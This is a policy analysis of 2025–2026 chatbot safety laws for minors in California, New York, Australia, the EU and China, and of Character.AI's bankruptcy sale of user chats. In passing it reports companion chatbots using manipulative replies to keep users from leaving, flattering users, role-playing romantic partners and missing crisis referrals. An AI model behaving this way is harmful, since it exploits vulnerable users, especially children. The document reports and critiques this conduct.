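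New York's first companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025 and has a narrower definition. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York business group, describes it as limited to systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by retaining past interactions, asking unsolicited questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. That description fits Replika well, but it applies less clearly to an assistant that has memory and mostly waits for questions.

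New York's second law was signed on 28 October 2026. As printed in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), it covers generative AI systems that users can talk or write to and that provide "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", without requiring any kind of relationship. The law calls these systems "covered AI companions", but they include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many homework apps. A customer service or research chatbot is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics.

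| Law | What brings a chatbot under it | ChatGPT and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| California's two laws | Ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Probably covered |
| New York's Article 47 | Design that simulates a sustained human relationship | Arguable |
| New York's 2026 law | Ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language | Covered |

### California's two laws

SB 243 has two main protections for users of any age. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. Nomi and Chub AI did not make such referrals in 2025, which would now be illegal in California. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

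The law gave known minors further protections, including a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Operators also had to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. This wording does not clearly cover written sexual role-play, which is the more common problem on companion apps.

From 1 July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the office will publish the data. These could be the first comparable figures for labs and companion companies. But a high number could mean that many users were in distress, that the company detected distress well, or that its system was oversensitive.

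California's second law, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, after it passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, which Adam's parents are suing over his death, supported the law.

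Under Adam's Law, an operator must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that excludes minors has to check ages and explain publicly how it does so, but little else. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that admits minors must also do the following:

- Assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.
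- Switch off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default.
- Limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day by default. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults.
- Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, flattering a child excessively, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging breaks.
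- Refer children to crisis services when needed.

Character.AI reported average use of about two hours a day, so the daily limit could affect many ordinary companion app users as well as the heaviest ones. The rule on breaks addresses a documented problem. De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps and found that five sometimes used manipulative replies to keep users from leaving.

When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text lets the operator either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher describes a stricter rule, reporting that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records, which could be very important in a lawsuit, for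 at least three years.

Adam's Law seems to leave a six-month gap in California's chatbot rules for minors. It repeals SB 243's specific protections for known minors, and because the repeal has no delayed start date, it should take effect with the rest of the law on 1 January 2027. Most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. Until then, California would have no chatbot-specific requirement for break reminders, although the general crisis protocol would still apply.

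Age checks on phone apps could also be weaker than they look, because companies will rely largely on an age signal from the operating system or app store, which may repeat a false age. Eichen and Leong report that, for websites, California's proposed regulations reject self-declaration and would allow methods such as facial age estimation or identity documents.

Adam's Law also requires independent audits, with the first due by 1 January 2029 for products already available. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares small firms a considerable expense, but OpenAI and Google will face audits years before a company like Nomi or Chai, even though the smaller companies had weaker safeguards in 2025. The law could therefore widen the gap in what outsiders know about the two kinds of company.

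### New York's twelve banned features

Article 47 of New York's General Business Law already requires AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*. The state's 2026 law will ban twelve "unsafe" features for minors from 1 January 2027.

The bans cover encouraging self-harm, sexually explicit material, secrecy and flattery. A chatbot also must not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the child. In Common Sense Media's October tests, ChatGPT answered "Are you cheating on me?" as the tester's partner, which would probably violate that rule.

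An operator can offer the banned features only to users who have passed an approved age check and are not known to be minors. It can accept a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be under 18. Until the state issues detailed regulations, it must also offer more than one age-check method, including one that either does not require a government document or lets the user stay anonymous to the operator.

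These rules affect Claude too, although Anthropic already excludes minors. Anthropic would have to check the ages of its users in New York or remove the banned features for them. An assistant could still answer most questions without those features, but a companion app would lose much of what it sells.

Some of the bans are very broad. One covers any suggestion that the chatbot is "a real or fictional individual or character that is human", which seems to rule out a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson. Another covers personal opinions even when the child asks for them, so an assistant might have to avoid saying which of two poems it prefers.

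Two of the bans could also interfere with crisis safeguards. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's mental health from a previous session or from more than twelve hours earlier. OpenAI's safety summaries use such information so that ChatGPT can recognise danger in a later conversation. California exempts information needed for a child's safety from its memory limits, but New York's text has no such exception.

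The other problem is a ban on unsolicited questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response to a prompt. If a teenager hints at suicide, the right response may be to ask about it directly. An operator could argue that the question responds to the hint, but it would be better if the state attorney general settled this in the regulations.

Under the New York law, the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said the law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

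LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that twelve states had passed some kind of consumer chatbot safety law by July 2026. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong, so it does not need to define a companion.

### The federal government

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how their chatbots affect children. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they test for harm, enforce age limits, make money from engagement and use personal information.

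The FTC named specific companies, so it did not have to define a companion. It included labs that never received eSafety's notices but left out Replika, Chai and Nomi. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so it did not accuse anyone of breaking the law or require new safeguards. How useful the inquiry is to the public depends on whether the FTC publishes the answers in enough detail to compare the companies.

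The GUARD Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. But as of 30 November 2026, no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

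According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, a December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws on free speech and interstate commerce grounds, and threatened to withhold funding from states with onerous rules. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so companies still have to prepare for the January deadlines.

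### Australia's codes and the companies that changed

Australia's age-restricted material codes took effect on 9 March 2026, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. They focus on the material a service can give a child, such as pornography or encouragement of self-harm, so they can also apply to assistants without a romantic persona. A company has to keep such material from under-18s even where adults may lawfully see it.

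Unlike eSafety's transparency notices, which only required answers about safeguards, the codes require the safeguards themselves.

Companies responded in different ways. Chub AI blocked Australian users, Chai ended free access to chat, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. Nomi said it had made or planned improvements to its age checks. eSafety links Chub AI's withdrawal to questions the regulator had asked about child protection, so the codes may not have been the only cause. Character.AI had announced its restriction on minors in October 2025 for all countries, while facing lawsuits in the United States, so Australian regulation was not a major cause of that change.

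Chub AI's withdrawal removed the service with the weakest safeguards of the four, but it probably affected few children. In eSafety's survey, 0.4% of children aged 10 to 17 had ever used Chub AI. That would be about 10,000 nationally, an estimate based on roughly eight children in the sample. Adults also lost access, unless they used a VPN to get around the block.

Legal requirements also do not ensure compliance. eSafety says Australian standards require companion companies to report both known and new child sexual exploitation and abuse material, but Chai, Nomi and Character.AI did not tell the regulator that they reported both in 2025.

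### Italy, the European Union and China

Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, which makes Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, which led the company to remove sexual role-play worldwide. In May 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for having no valid legal basis for processing data, an inadequate privacy policy and insufficient age checks, according to Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC.

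The GDPR applies to any company that handles Europeans' personal data, so it covers both ChatGPT and Replika. But a privacy regulator can address emotional dependence only indirectly. Italy's order also abruptly changed Replika for users in other countries.

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative and deceptive AI systems. To apply the ban to a companion app, an authority must show that the app's manipulation caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that this requirement often excludes psychological harm and that the law does not define manipulation clearly enough. A companion that makes a user gradually more isolated could fall outside the ban even if its maker designed it to be hard to leave.

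Other EU laws cover parts of the problem. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their risks and undergo annual audits, but most companion companies are too small for these requirements to apply. Consumer law prohibits unfair commercial practices by companies of any size, though national authorities enforce it separately. The clinic wants the planned Digital Fairness Act to ban addictive features and personalisation that exploits users.

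China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. They covered services that simulate human personality and interact emotionally with users, so whether they applied to a general assistant could depend on how it behaved. The draft required providers to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, obtain a guardian's consent before a minor could use emotional companionship services, and have a person take over a conversation when a user explicitly mentioned suicide. Providing human takeover would be a much greater burden for a company the size of Nomi than displaying a helpline number.

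### A general duty of care or a list of rules

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care toward minors and to require companies to run safety evaluations and publish the results. A duty of care would require a company to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, but let it choose which ones. The group argues that companies can abandon voluntary commitments that become inconvenient, and that they have strong commercial reasons to increase engagement.

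The main advantage of a general duty of care is that it can cover harms lawmakers did not anticipate. For example, a rule against romantic language wouldn't stop a chatbot from warmly agreeing with a child's false medical belief. Under a duty of care, a company would have to consider that risk once research such as that by Ibrahim and colleagues had made it foreseeable.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that mandatory risk assessments would probably have caught the missed crisis referrals that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens. This is plausible, but OpenAI already tests its crisis responses, so an assessment would help only if it used better tests or stopped a faulty product from launching.

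A list of banned features gives companies clearer instructions because a tester can check for specific behaviour, such as claiming to be human or simulating romance with a child, without proving that a child was harmed. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supported New York's bill partly because it would restrict features that simulate companionship. However, such lists could also prohibit useful behaviour.

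The Business Council objected to an earlier draft, which would even have banned chatbots from calling themselves "I". It warned that a chatbot tutor couldn't tell a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." Lawmakers later dropped the ban on first-person pronouns, but the rules on opinions and flattery could still prohibit that remark. California's ban on praise "disproportionate to the context" is better because it still lets a tutor praise good work.

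Free speech objections are stronger against some rules than others. A company would find it hard to argue that a time limit or a crisis referral suppresses an idea, but a ban on opinions restricts what the chatbot may express. Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case drew a similar distinction between defects in an app and the ideas expressed in it, although she did not decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A duty of care could still restrict speech, since a company afraid of being sued might block lawful discussion of suicide or sex.

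The Business Council also raised privacy concerns, because checking ages means collecting sensitive information about adults. New York requires immediate deletion of that information, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since users still have to hand it over. California lets companies give everyone the child protections instead of checking ages. That works reasonably well for an assistant but not for a romantic companion.

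The cost of complying with a law depends, for small firms, on how it is enforced as well as what it requires. The draft that the Business Council attacked let individuals sue for punitive damages and presumed, in some cases where a minor self-harmed, that the chatbot was the cause. New York's final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, which removes much of the risk of private lawsuits. A duty of care could be more expensive for a seven-person company than a list of required precautions, because the company would have to work out which precautions a court would consider reasonable.

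California's combination of specific rules and risk assessments seems the best of these approaches. Outsiders can test the behaviour that the rules cover, and the assessments can find problems the rules don't cover. The main weakness of California's approach is the long audit exemption. A cheaper test for small companies, such as a standard set of conversations in which users are in crisis or say goodbye, would provide useful evidence well before 2032.

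### Whether the gap is narrowing

The laws are probably narrowing the gap in crisis response between companion chatbot companies and frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic referred users to helplines before California and New York required it, but Nomi and Chub AI did not. The same requirement therefore forces a larger change at the companion companies, if the states enforce it.

The laws are more likely to push companion companies to exclude minors than to build safer versions for them. Under Adam's Law, an adults-only company avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and time limits that apply to a lab that keeps its teenage users. Character.AI also chose to exclude minors, after its teen version failed to resolve the company's concerns.

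Some children will move to services that ignore the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that teenagers may choose chatbots with fewer safeguards. Regulators also have limited power over foreign websites and open-weight models that people run on their own computers. But Chub AI's departure from Australia is weak evidence that regulation mainly drives services away, because the other three companies stayed and reported changes. Blocking a service also makes it harder for children to find, even if some people can evade the block.

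These laws protect adults much less than minors. In California, adult users are entitled to a crisis referral when needed, and to a notice that the chatbot is artificial if it could pass for human. Once a company has established that a user is an adult, Adam's Law does not limit how much the chatbot flatters them, how many notifications it sends or how long they can use it.

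## Character.AI's bankruptcy and what became of its safety commitments

A company, or whoever buys it, can drop a safeguard that no law requires. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy less than a year after it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Under the terms of its sale, little would oblige a new owner to keep that limit.

### The filing and the auction

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which lets a company keep operating while a US court supervises how it deals with its debts. The company planned to sell or license nearly all its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with claims against the old company generally can't pursue a buyer who acquires its assets on those terms.

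In a court filing the next day, the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", Bot Mutiny reported. Adams, the chief executive, also cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

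Disney made the first offer, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. On 14 November, Character.AI chose an opening bidder for the app itself, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old company that offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge accepted the bid only on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

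On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the brand, the apps and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Investors had valued the whole company at $1 billion in 2023.

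The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, so neither was final as of 5 December 2026. If the deal with Smirks and Pangs fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform.

### Whether the company could afford its safeguards

The best figures on Character.AI's finances come from Adams's sworn declaration, as reported by 404 Media and repeated in Bot Mutiny. The table shows the 2026 totals, which cover January to August, as monthly averages.

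| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Subscription revenue, best month | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

The company halved its computing bill in two years, partly by moving to open-weight models and cheaper chips, but its best month of revenue would not have covered the 2026 bill. The product's popularity made the shortfall harder to fix because computing costs rise with every conversation (PYMNTS, *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship*, 2026). A subscriber who chats for two hours a day costs much more to serve than one who chats for ten minutes, but may pay the same.

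Safeguards were probably a small part of Character.AI's financial problems. If each of the 37 trust and safety staff it reported in 2025 cost $200,000 a year, and filters added 10% to the 2026 computing bill (both invented assumptions), the safety budget would have been about $1.3 million a month. Cutting all of it would have removed only about 15% of the loss. That budget would still have taken a quarter of the company's revenue in its best month, so it would be a serious expense for a companion company close to breaking even. Weak safeguards can also cost money by leading to lawsuits.

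The reported figures do not isolate the effect of ending open-ended chat for minors. The change must have reduced computing costs as well as any revenue from those users. By one estimate it affected about 2 million people, but reported monthly users fell by about 8 million, from about 20 million to 12 million. Unless far more users were minors than that estimate suggests, most of the decline had other causes.

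Financial trouble can weaken safeguards in less direct ways. Character.AI cut its headcount, and many employees left because they doubted the company would last. It also introduced advertising in mid-2025, which gave it a reason to keep people chatting longer just as critics were asking it to limit prolonged use.

Google's financial position is very different. Its parent company paid $2.7 billion for Character.AI's technology in 2024, enough to cover more than 22 years of Character.AI's computing at the 2025 rate. In the 404 Media article that Bot Mutiny summarises, Koebler argues that high costs affect many AI companies, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised new money, while Google and Meta can also subsidise AI with advertising. On this view, a lab can pay for safeguards with money from investors or advertising, so its chatbot revenue doesn't have to cover them.

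Nomi has only seven employees, so its wage bill must be a small fraction of Character.AI's. But hiring as many safety staff as Character.AI had would make it six times as large. It can more realistically afford measures that need few people, such as a helpline banner or a free classifier that somebody else maintains. Character.AI's bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that companion companies can't afford basic safeguards, but better evidence that they may struggle to pay for the human review and repeated testing that labs can fund.

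### What a new owner could undo

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general sent the court a notice about the sale. They warned that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The company had itself stressed that the limits were voluntary. When Kentucky sued, LegalReader quoted a spokesperson as saying that Character.AI had gone "much further than the law requires".

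The states wanted nine conditions in any sale, but the company's template contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November did mention users' consent, age checks and minors, but these were assurances from the seller to the buyer that would expire when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The contract did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after that.

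The contract also required a court order that protected the buyer from liability for earlier conversations and imposed no duties the buyer had not accepted. The only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The buyer could therefore keep every written rule without hiring the moderators and engineers who enforce them.

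Once the new rules in California and New York take effect in 2027, a buyer that reopened romantic chat to teenagers would break the law in both states. It would have more freedom in states without such rules.

Character.AI said in its auction announcement that Smirks and Pangs was "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the platform. A state might be able to sue if that statement proved false, as several have sued OpenAI over its safety claims. But the suit would come after the buyer had removed the protection, while a condition in the sale order would apply from the first day.

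### The fate of users' chats

The planned sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the total comes from company records cited in Kentucky's complaint. Each history is linked to a profile, an IP address and possibly other location data. The data also includes Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged. A buyer could use these scores to protect people or to find vulnerable customers.

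Forty-two attorneys general, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia, objected to the sale on 23 November. They had also objected to Disney's licence (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). The table lists their main objections to the sale of the platform and the company's answers.

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| The company had told users it did not sell personal information for money | Its privacy policy permits the transfer, and the buyer will run the app rather than trade in data |
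| The sale includes children's chats | No accounts or data of under-18 users will transfer |
| The buyer need not follow the privacy policy or honour requests to delete data | The buyer is committed to the same privacy standards |
| The buyer could resell the data or pass it to a new owner | None in the auction announcement |
| Bidders received information about safety failures that the court and users had not seen | None in the auction announcement |
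| Nobody knew who was behind the bidder | The company named Octave Advisors after the judge made this a condition |

The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms and to exclude sensitive data as well as children's chats. Federal law already bars companies from sharing personal information about a child under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" and asked for a privacy ombudsman, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026). On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court has since ordered the appointment, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney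 general, described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman must report to the court before any sale and can propose protections, but the judge will decide whether to impose them.

Excluding minors' accounts would meet one of the states' main demands, but if the company relies on the ages people gave at sign-up, it will still transfer the chats of children who claimed to be adults. The states also objected to selling chats that adults wrote when they were minors. A 19-year-old who joined at 15 no longer has an under-18 account, so the buyer may receive the chats that user wrote as a minor.

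Character.AI told eSafety that it used chat histories for fine-tuning, so its models may have learned from minors' conversations even if the buyer never receives the chats themselves. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale of both the data and the models until it knows how the company built the models.

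The company's best argument for transferring chat histories is that existing users will keep them, along with their characters. This matters to people who still use the app, because suddenly losing a companion can cause distress. But of the about 163 million people who have ever used Character.AI, only about 12 million now use it each month, and the argument doesn't justify transferring the histories of everyone who has left.

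It would be better to ask active adult users for consent the next time they log in. The genetic testing company 23andMe rejected a similar demand during its bankruptcy, calling it impractical with 13 million customers, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Several states then agreed not to oppose the company's sale in return for safeguards that included a permanent right to delete genetic data, and the court approved the sale in 2025. Character.AI could ask for consent more easily because its active users open the app often. It could delete the histories of people who never return.

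### Voluntary promises at the labs

The labs' safety commitments are largely voluntary too. No law made Anthropic restrict Claude to adults or publish where its models fall short in discussions of self-harm. OpenAI chose to create Trusted Contact and could withdraw it wherever the law does not require something similar.

A well-funded lab is less likely to have to sell its users' chats or dismiss its moderators, but it can still choose to change its safety commitments. A judge must approve the sale of Character.AI, and state officials can object before it closes. OpenAI, by contrast, only had to publish a new version of its Model Spec to loosen its rules on erotica in February 2025.
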